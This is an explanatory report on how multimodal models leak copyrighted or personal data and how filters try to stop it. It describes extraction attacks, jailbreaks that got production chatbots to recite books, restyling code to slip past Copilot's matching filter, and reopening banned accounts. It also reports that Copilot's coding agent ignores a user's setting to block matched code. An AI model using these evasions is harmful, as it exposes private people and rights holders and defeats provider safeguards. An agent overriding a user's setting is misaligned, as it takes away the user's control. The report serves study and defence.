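# Private information and harmful content in the outputs of multimodal AI models, and what filters have done about them

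## How unwanted content gets into an answer, and where it can be stopped

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of material, here text and images. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude all run on such models. These models sometimes give users things they should not have, such as pages of a copyrighted book, a stranger's home address, the place where somebody took a photograph, a sexual image of a real person, or help with building a weapon. Providers try to prevent this with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and with filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A production model is the model as the public uses it, with its provider's safeguards in place.

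Most filters contain a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category such as weapons instructions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier for text and images that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. The flag depends on a score threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold makes the filter stop more harmful material, but also more harmless material.

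### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger to a chatbot, asks where the stranger was standing, and asks for an altered version of the picture.

A provider can first step in with an input filter, which checks the request before the model answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two such checks for pictures (a system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards). First, a language model compares the request with the company's policy and can refuse it. If the request goes through, another model examines the wording and the uploaded photograph together, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can produce a malicious edit. Providers can also use an input check to steer the reply instead of refusing the request. When a classifier at Anthropic detects signs that a user wants spam or malware,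 the company can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this response steering.

Once a request reaches the model, refusal training takes effect. Companies measure its effect alone by switching the filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of those about high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The gap overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had built the prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier models. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Refusals of harmless biology requests also rose slightly, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Since GPT-5,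 OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", answers that help as far as the policy allows, rather than simply comply or refuse. OpenAI found this both safer and more helpful than the older training.

If the model does answer, the text usually streams to the user a few words at a time. An output filter can wait for the whole answer, which makes the user wait too, or scan the text as it streams, which may catch unwanted content only after the user has seen it. Amazon's cloud service lets its customers choose how its filter handles streaming. By default, the filter holds back one or more chunks of text until it has scanned them, which adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026).

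OpenAI uses a more selective method for higher-risk uses of Astra. Small classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. All conversations also go through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides only whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber risk, and a slower reasoning model checks whatever the classifier passes on. This saves a great deal of computing, but the slower model never checks what the fast one misses.

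When a filter blocks an answer partway through, the user keeps whatever has already arrived. OpenAI warns developers that errors from its cybersecurity checks can interrupt a stream, and Microsoft labels replies that its content filter has cut short. An answer can also look harmless by itself, so Anthropic built the newer version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block weapons instructions, to use a single classifier that scores each output together with the request that led to it.

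OpenAI's two-stage monitoring covers weapons and hacking, so it would not help the stranger in the photograph. Microsoft offers an output filter for personal information, which scans the model's text for anything that identifies an individual. Such a filter has difficulty telling public information from private, because a pizzeria's phone number has the same form as a private person's.

The altered picture is simpler to handle in one respect, because the provider can hold it until it is complete. At OpenAI, a safety model checks the finished image before the user sees any of it.

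The last controls apply after an answer is delivered. Anthropic backs its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run offline, where speed matters less. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI may respond to an account's record by monitoring it more closely, blocking more strictly, removing some capabilities, or banning it. Many people use a model through another company's app, so the provider may not know who they are. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that it can block that person without cutting off the whole app. If a developer's traffic repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold, OpenAI emails a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the developer's access to the model.

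### Where the content comes from

Which of these checks has a chance depends on how the content got into the answer in the first place.

Some unwanted content is copied from the training data. Training can store particular examples in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is called memorisation. Getting the model to output those examples exactly or nearly exactly is called extraction, and researchers have recovered long passages of books this way. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, groups extraction with membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. Copying is the only source of unwanted content that a provider can reduce before the model exists, by removing material from the training data. OpenAI says that it filters its data to reduce personal information.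 Because copied content has an original, a filter can also, in principle, compare the output with a list of protected texts.

Cleaning a model's training data does not affect what the model fetches from the web. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the internet over many steps and analyses the text, images and PDFs it finds. Such a system may find a stranger's address the day after it goes online, and that address is more likely to be current than one the model memorised two years ago.

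In other cases the model infers the answer from what the user supplied, and no page or training example contains it. The photograph of the stranger might show a tram, a shop sign and a type of kerb that occur together in only one district of one city. Input filters have little to detect, because the photograph and the question are both ordinary. The output is a place name, and it is harmful because of the user's purpose, which the user may never state.

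A model can also generate unwanted content that did not exist before. OpenAI names this as the main new hazard of its image model, whose greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images of real people. Providers can't catch new images by comparing them with known ones. Anthropic, for instance, checks uploaded images against hashes (short digital fingerprints) of known child sexual abuse material, which works only for files already in the database. For a new image, the provider needs a classifier that can judge what the image shows.

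Finally, a model can reveal documents from its context, which consists of the conversation, the system prompt, and any files or emails that a user or employer has connected. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with messaging, email and sales software, using deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra leaked data at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but did not lower Astra's, which was 4.5%. A content classifier is poorly suited to catching these leaks, because the same line from a salary spreadsheet is a proper answer for the head of payroll and a breach for a colleague.

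Filters on a model's answers cannot stop leaks from hacked storage or exposed chat logs, because that information escapes without appearing in an answer.

### Recall, false positives and precision

A filter can fail by letting harmful content through or by stopping harmless content, and each failure has its own measure. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

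$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all harmful items}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful items flagged}}{\text{all items flagged}}$$

Companies tend to publish recall. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that in a test of the company's previous image system, the checks together caught 658 of 685 violating images in the standard mode, a recall of 96.1%. Precision is harder to report because it depends on both the filter and how often real users make harmful requests.

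Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The filter raises about 595 flags and 95 of them are right, so its precision is about 16%. Precision is this low, even though both of the filter's rates sound excellent, because there are ten thousand times as many harmless exchanges as harmful ones. If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same filter would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, for a precision of 95%. In the original case, it would need a false-positive rate below 0.01% for half its flags to be right.

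This is why a single flag is better used to prompt a second look than to punish anyone, and providers mostly use it that way. OpenAI tells users in its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they broke the rules. But when OpenAI is highly confident that someone using another company's app has broken the rules, it blocks that person's code entirely, and it says it cannot currently undo such a block.

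False flags affect some people more than others, especially those whose ordinary work resembles prohibited activity. Anthropic, for example, warns security professionals that its classifiers may block work it permits. The language of a text can also matter. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, cites a study in which a widely used classifier of online comments was significantly more likely to rate a text as toxic if it was in German.

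Tightening a system usually makes it refuse more benign requests as well as more harmful ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on, and OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%, so false positives rose from 1% to 4.7%. The 4.7% figure doesn't carry over to everyday chats, since the questions in a biosecurity test are presumably much closer to the line between benign and harmful than everyday ones. It may be about right for a working biologist.

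Adding layers is the other way to raise recall, and its value depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. OpenAI reported that training its 2025 ChatGPT agent averted bad outputs for 88% of inputs on one test set and that the agent's monitor scored 84% on another, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch's critical review of the launch. If the two failed independently, about 2% of harmful requests (12% of 16%) would get past both. If the monitor missed every request that got past the training, 12% would. With this in mind, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers.

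### Trying again

All of these rates describe a single attempt, and a determined user makes many. Say that each attempt gets through 5% of the time and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or about 64%. Fourteen attempts are enough for better-than-even odds, and 59 for 95%. Some tests now count this way. In one of them OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of attempts and credits the model with a success only if it avoids unsafe help in every one.

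Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Someone who rewords a request still faces a filter with the same weaknesses. In the extreme case, 5% of requests always get through and the other 95% never do, so trying a request 20 times succeeds 5% of the time, the same as trying it once. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and do better on the next try, as OpenAI's automated attackers do over several turns. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can then get answers to most or all questions in a forbidden area.

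The provider can also learn from repeated attempts. After a series of risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests, OpenAI may temporarily add extra checks to every request from the account, whatever the subject, so the 5% shrinks.

A ban limits the number of attempts. If a provider closed each account at its third blocked request, a user with one account would have a 14% chance of success instead of 64%. With seven accounts, the user would have 21 attempts and the chance would rise to 66%. How well a ban works therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open another account. OpenAI acknowledges that some people it has banned for illegal activity try to return under new accounts, and says that its investigators monitor for this. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will be effective against persistent users, because they can open new accounts.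 A strict rule would also close some harmless users' accounts, since at a false-positive rate of 0.05% such a user can expect three wrong flags in every 6,000 exchanges.

How much a single harmful answer matters depends on what the user wants. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make biological weapons would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one answer getting past one layer is less worrying than sustained access, and that refusals, blocks and bans together create enough friction. The arithmetic supports this if attempts are independent. With a 5% chance of success on each of 20 attempts, the chance of at least ten successes is about one in 90 million. A universal jailbreak would invalidate that calculation, and BlueDot Impact warns that for very powerful models a single successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. Friction offers little protection when the user wants a home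 address or a sexual image of a real person, because one success is enough and a later ban does not take the answer back.

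## Books and code copied from training data

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and they memorise some of that text. Image models also memorise some photographs. Researchers have measured the copying of text since at least 2020, first in models that anyone could download and later in commercial chatbots.

### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

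GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used it to generate 600,000 samples of text, inspected 1,800 that looked like possible copies of its training data, and confirmed 604. Of these, 46 contained the names of individuals, not counting people in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. The 604 copies are 0.1% of the samples, but the researchers called this an extremely loose lower bound because they had checked so few.

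Larger models copied more, and models were more likely to copy text that appeared more often in their training data. One page in GPT-2's training data repeated the same web links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every link that appeared at least 33 times, while the smallest version, with less than a tenth as many parameters, reproduced none in the same test. The repetition can all be on one page, so a text doesn't have to be famous for a model to memorise it. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in a single training document. It also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the web, so taking down a page does not remove its text from a model already trained on it.

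Unlike GPT-2, a research model with almost no safeguards, GPT-3.5 Turbo was a production model behind ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported that it seemed to reproduce almost no training data in standard tests. The researchers then found a kind of request that made it stop responding like a chatbot and write like a raw web page, and it emitted training data about 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that a larger budget would yield at least ten times as much.

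OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues compared the outputs with nine terabytes of text from the web. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row were identical, which is about 38 words. This method missed many copied passages. When they searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 in their own collection.

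The extracted text included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, sexually explicit text and the abstract of a paper in *Nature*. To find out how much was personal, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for details such as phone and fax numbers, email and street addresses, social media handles and birthdays, then checked whether these appeared in their web collection. They found real, memorised personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. That rate is for a model under attack and is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. Unlike the GPT-2 study, it also doesn't separate private people from businesses.

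Nasr and colleagues also took 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, this time in an ordinary request. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related model with less chat training completed 75%. This explains why nobody had noticed the memorised text. Chat training had hidden it without removing it, so a tester who used only ordinary requests would have missed nearly all of it.

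The researchers notified OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published 90 days later. In December, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT now flagged requests of this kind as a violation of its terms of service. Neowin found that the terms did not mention such requests, although they prohibited automated extraction of data.

In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), a post that accompanied their paper, the researchers had already argued that a block like this would patch one exploit but leave the underlying vulnerability. The model would still have memorised its training data, and a different request might extract it. Later work on models with downloadable weights supports this argument. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) used a different approach to extract verbatim training text in up to 18.8% of responses from a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3, compared with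 2.8% for an earlier technique. Their method needs access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for a model like ChatGPT.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

In 2025, two American judges ruled that training a model on books can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Both noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. In a case that the rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics, a German court found that both the outputs and the text stored in the model could infringe copyright, and OpenAI appealed.

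In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether books could be extracted from four production models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using eleven books still in copyright in the United States, including *1984*, *The Hobbit* and *The Hunger Games*, and two that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. They chose most of the books because earlier research had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorised them heavily, so the sample leans towards books that models copy well.

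The researchers gave each model the opening sentence or so of a book and asked for the text that followed. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, sometimes hundreds of times. They supplied no further text from the book, so any other matching text came from the model. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could reproduce the text that followed its opening.

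#### Near-verbatim recall

A long copy nearly always contains small slips, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerates a wrong word here and there without counting chance resemblances. They called it near-verbatim recall. A program finds the stretches of words that the output shares exactly with the book, in the same order. It joins stretches separated by a word or two and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything shorter than 100 words. The matching words that survive, divided by the length of the book, give the score:

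$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the surviving passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

In an invented example, a model reproduces the first 240 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, and reproduces the next 159. It then makes up its own version of the middle, which includes one 30-word sentence from the original, and finishes with the story's exact last 80 words. The program joins the two opening stretches, because only one word separates them, and counts 399 matching words. It discards the 30-word sentence and the 80-word ending as too short. The near-verbatim recall is 399 out of 1,000, or 39.9%, although the model reproduced 509 words.

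Ahmed and colleagues made the measure strict because they could not see what the companies had trained on. They wanted passages long enough that only memorisation could explain them. Text in the wrong order may not count at all, and a passage the model repeats counts once.

#### Results

These results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run per model. The cost covers only the requests for more text.

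| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Jailbreak needed? | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against using the table to rank the models. They do not claim that Claude memorises more than the other models, or that GPT-4.1 is harder to extract text from. They tuned the settings separately for each model to get as much text as they could, and they jailbroke only two of the models. With Gemini, changing the settings alone made a large difference to how much of the book came out. A fair comparison would need a much larger, controlled study.

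GPT-4.1 scored only 4% because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter, supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals. The model had therefore memorized some of the later chapters, and the 4% measures how well its refusals held up against one procedure.

For this book, the jailbreak took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. For most books, it took between ten and a thousand times as many attempts on GPT-4.1 as on Claude. But the attempts were automated and cheap, so needing 5,179 of them did not stop the researchers.

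Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, so Harry Potter was not typical. But Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% in three other cases. None of the four models got past the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words.

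The models also wrote thousands of words that the measure does not count. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote a version of the opening scene with the same characters and mostly the same events. Copyright law covers more than word-for-word copying, so such text might matter in court. The researchers left that question to lawyers.

Refusals and filters did little to interrupt the runs once they had started. Only GPT-4.1 regularly refused to continue. Grok refused once, on the 24th request for more of *1984*. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to a notice about reciting copyrighted material, which suggests that Google was checking the output against known works. The researchers found settings that made these empty replies less of an obstacle.

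Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended on December 9. The researchers published their findings in January 2026.

These extractions show that the models had memorised the books and that the safeguards of the time did not reliably stop them from reproducing the text. Extraction is an impractical way to steal a book, because a run on Claude often cost more than $100 and produced an imperfect copy with some passages repeated.

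### Filters that compare the output with known text

Since 2022, the code-hosting site GitHub has offered a filter that checks the output of Copilot, its AI programming assistant, for copied code. Programmers may want the filter because public code often comes with a licence that sets conditions on reuse. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 could reproduce source code verbatim but almost never included its authorship notice or terms of use.

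The original version of Copilot's filter let users block suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). The current version compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of all the public repositories on GitHub. If the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot does not show the matching suggestion. Otherwise, the user can see a link to the original code and the name of its licence, if it has one. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match, so most programmers lose very few suggestions by blocking them.

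GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it lacks the newest code, and it does not include private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. The filter can also flag code that nobody copied. GitHub suggests testing the filter by asking Copilot for "fizz buzz", a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. The answer will usually match public code because there are few sensible ways to write the program. Requiring a fairly long match reduces such false positives but cannot eliminate them.

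Copilot's coding agent works through a programming task by itself and hands back the finished changes. It ignores the setting to block matches, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Instead, it uses the matching code and records a link to the original in its session log. Blocking would be especially useful here, because somebody has to read the log to find the link, and people use an agent partly so that they don't have to follow every step.

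#### Near-copies

A more basic weakness of filters that look for exact copies is that they miss copies written in a different style. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested Copilot with blocking switched on by asking for a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly computes the inverse of a square root. When they began the function in its original form, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they began it in a different style, Copilot completed it in that style. The code did the same thing line by line, but the filter didn't block it because the characters no longer matched.

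In some cases, users didn't need a trick to get copied text past the filter. When given the beginning of a text that appeared many times in public data, Copilot sometimes continued it with a misspelling, different capitals or different spacing. These changes were enough to pass the filter, though a person would have called the result a copy.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree, for models whose training data is public. Before the model adds each new token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens on a list taken from the training data. If it would, the model has to choose a different token, so no run on the list can appear in the output.

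The list has to be small enough to search at every step. MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an entry but occasionally gives a false match. For a training set of about 800 gigabytes, the table was 1.6 gigabytes with only repeated text and 40.5 gigabytes with everything. The researchers found that using the filter did not make the model worse at other tasks.

The MemFree filter was tested on four versions of GPT-Neo, an open model, using passages known to be in its training data. Each continuation was scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original, and anything above 0.75 counted as a near-copy. Without MemFree, the larger models copied more closely than the smaller ones. With it, the average score was much lower, at about 0.6 for models of every size. But some continuations remained close to the original, because the model changed a token where the filter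 forced it to and then carried on as before. Many of these were lists of numbers.

If a model copies a 1,000-word passage but changes every tenth word, a filter that looks for runs of ten matching words passes all of it, because no run is longer than nine words. Near-verbatim recall, a measure that joins matching stretches across small gaps, would give the same text a score of 90%.

Exact matching also understates how much models memorise. In tests without a filter, the same researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they counted near-copies as well as exact copies.

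The obvious remedy is to block near-copies too, and GitHub now says that Copilot withholds a suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". GitHub doesn't explain how close a near match must be, so it's hard to know how many of the 2022 failures the change would prevent. Looser matching also blocks more text that wasn't copied. Ippolito and colleagues cautioned that their own 0.75 threshold missed some copies and wrongly flagged other text, and that it could produce many false positives if a provider used it as a filter. They expected that filters would need repeated updates to catch new evasions, since a capable model can restyle a memorised text in more ways than anyone can list in advance.

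Near-verbatim recall would be awkward to use as a filter for a different reason. Ahmed and colleagues could wait for the whole output and compare it with one book they had already chosen, but a provider would have to compare every answer with millions of works while the user waits. If the user asks for a book one page at a time, no single answer contains the whole book.

### Copied personal information

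The book study shows that production models can memorize very long texts and output them despite their safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that they will output a private person's phone number. A popular novel appears in training data many times, in pirated copies, extracts and quotations, while a private number may appear only once or twice, and whether GPT-2 memorized a text depended on how often it was repeated. The companies also try to remove personal information before training, as OpenAI says it does.

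Repetition on a single page was enough for GPT-2 to memorize text, and a personal detail can easily repeat, for instance in the signature at the bottom of every message in a mailing list. Larger models need fewer repetitions.

Matching filters also work poorly for personal information. A phone number has about a dozen characters, far below Copilot's 150, and a filter that blocked every match of a dozen characters would often block ordinary phrases. In the GPT-Neo experiments, MemFree's list held only runs of tokens that appeared at least ten times in the training data, so it would have left out an address that appeared once. A provider could instead keep a list of private details to block, but it would first have to collect them.

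Memorisation is harder to measure for email addresses than for long passages. A 100-word match is almost certainly memorised, but a model can produce a correct email address without having memorised it. If a company's addresses in the training data all consist of a first name, a dot and a surname, the model can construct another from an employee's name.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) report one of the few recent measurements specific to personal information. They further trained several small models on the Enron emails, a large public collection of messages from the bankrupt energy company. For 3,000 passages containing an email address and 3,000 containing a phone number, they gave each model the preceding 100 tokens and measured how likely it was to produce the exact address or number. To reduce guessing, they left out any email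 passage in which another address appeared.

Some of the models were ordinary language models, which write one token after another. Others were diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Luo and colleagues counted a detail as recoverable if 10,000 attempts would give at least a 50% chance of getting it right at least once. The results given here for the diffusion models are from filling in one token at a time, which made copying most likely.

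| Model | Email addresses recoverable | Phone numbers recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 of 3,000 (7.1%) | 5 of 3,000 (0.2%) |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | 16 of 3,000 (0.5%) | 0 of 3,000 |
| Diffusion, 8 billion parameters (LLaDA) | 179 of 3,000 (6.0%) | 23 of 3,000 (0.8%) |

The two smaller models had identical training data, so the gap between them probably comes from how they learn and generate text. Part of the equally striking gap between email addresses and phone numbers may come from guessing, since the name that an address is built from often appears just before it, while nothing in a message hints at the digits of a phone number. Luo and colleagues cite their own earlier argument that cues in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation.

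The definition of "recoverable" is generous. A detail counts if the model has an even chance of getting it right at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, which requires a success rate of only about one in 14,400 per attempt. The researchers could recognise the right answer because they already had it. A stranger looking for somebody's number would have thousands of different answers and no way to tell which was correct, unless the right one came up far more often than the rest. For the ordinary model, 139 email addresses but only three phone numbers met a stricter test, which required a 99% chance of success within 10,000 attempts. Even these need a success rate of only about one in 2,200 per attempt.

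The experiment also made copying easier than it would be in a chatbot, because the models had just been trained on the emails and the researchers supplied the exact words that came before each missing detail. But the models were far smaller than commercial ones, which would tend to make copying harder. The percentages therefore do not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. Nasr and colleagues' 16.9% came from a production model, but that model is now three years old, and OpenAI has since blocked the attack they used.

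Models can also do harm by combining personal information incorrectly. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes joined unrelated memorised fragments. It once wrote a news story about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named a person who had died in the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. A filter that compared this story with the training data could find a source for each fragment but not for the accusation.

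## Stable Diffusion: copied photographs and a first safety filter

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes pictures from text descriptions. Stability AI released it in August 2022 for anyone to download. Its training pictures came from LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, so outsiders can compare the model's output with its training data.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a picture $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the model has to predict the noise:

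$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ sets the mixture, from pure noise at 0 to a clean picture at 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise the program added. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and has the model remove a little at a time, often over about 50 steps. The user's prompt, converted into numbers, guides every step.

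Many different pictures usually fit a prompt, so different starting noise leads to different results. But if the same photograph appeared in training hundreds of times with the same caption, the model can reduce its error by memorising that photograph and reproducing it when given the caption. Wen, Liu and colleagues observed in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) that the starting noise hardly matters for a memorised prompt, because the model produces the same picture every time.

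### The 2023 extraction study

Several of the researchers who later extracted text from ChatGPT first tried image models. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million pictures, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023, usually cited as Carlini et al.).

The researchers expected copies to be rare, so they searched where copies were most likely. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or text into a vector, or list of numbers, to find training pictures with many near-duplicates. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 images were nearly identical to each other, they treated those images as suspected copies.

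To confirm a copy, they measured its distance from the training picture. A computer stores a picture as a list of colour values, here scaled from 0 to 1. For two pictures $a$ and $b$ with $d$ values each, the distance is

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. A picture saved as a medium-quality JPEG has a distance of about 0.02 from the original. Nasr and colleagues counted an image as a copy if its distance from a training picture was at most 0.15.

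They found 94 copies this way. Checking the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

All these pictures were already on the public web, but the people in them may not have wanted them there. Nasr and colleagues noted that LAION includes medical images of patients that somebody had released by mistake.

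Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers cautioned that this figure overstates how much repetition copying requires, because they had searched only among heavily duplicated pictures. A hundred duplicates made up about one in a million of the training pictures. Fewer duplicates can be enough when the training set is small. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) cites an experiment on 2,500 celebrity portraits in which repeating pictures five times increased memorisation.

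Google's Imagen, which was not public at the time, copied training pictures at a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion. The researchers tried the 1,000 most duplicated captions and recovered 23 training pictures, a rate of 2.3%. Part of the gap must come from testing only the top 1,000 captions instead of the top 350,000. Another test gives better evidence that Imagen was less private. The researchers tried to extract training pictures that were unlike any others. Imagen reproduced three of 500, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The researchers thought this was because Imagen was more than twice as large and had trained for longer on fewer pictures. For a private person, those three pictures are more worrying than the 109 that Stable Diffusion copied, because a family photograph is unlikely to be online a hundred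 times.

### Why a recognisable face is not always a copy

When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable picture of him. They did not count it as a copy, because its distance from every training picture was above 0.3. The model had been trained on many photographs of Obama and could generate his face in a new pose and setting without reproducing any one of them. The researchers acknowledged that such pictures could still harm people's privacy.

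The same distinction applies to fictional characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. It still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader, presumably because people photograph costumes and toys. Neither comparing the output with film stills nor checking the training photographs' licences would catch these images.

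The distance measure can also miss real copies. Suppose a model reproduces a photograph of a living room perfectly except for the carpet, which fills a ninth of the picture and has every colour value off by 0.6. The distance is $\sqrt{0.36/9} = 0.2$, so the image would not count as a copy.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that models often reproduced product photographs almost entirely but changed one part, such as the carpet in an advertisement for flooring. Webster called these copies "template verbatims" and detected them by masking the part that varied before measuring the distance between the generated image and the training image.

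### Removing duplicates

The obvious remedy is to delete repeated pictures before training. Webster cites an analysis in which almost a third of LAION's two billion English-captioned pictures were near-duplicates. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates, and Webster compared that version with the first and with several other models.

| Model | Duplicates removed? | Exact copies | Exact copies of a picture with a different caption | Template copies |
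|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
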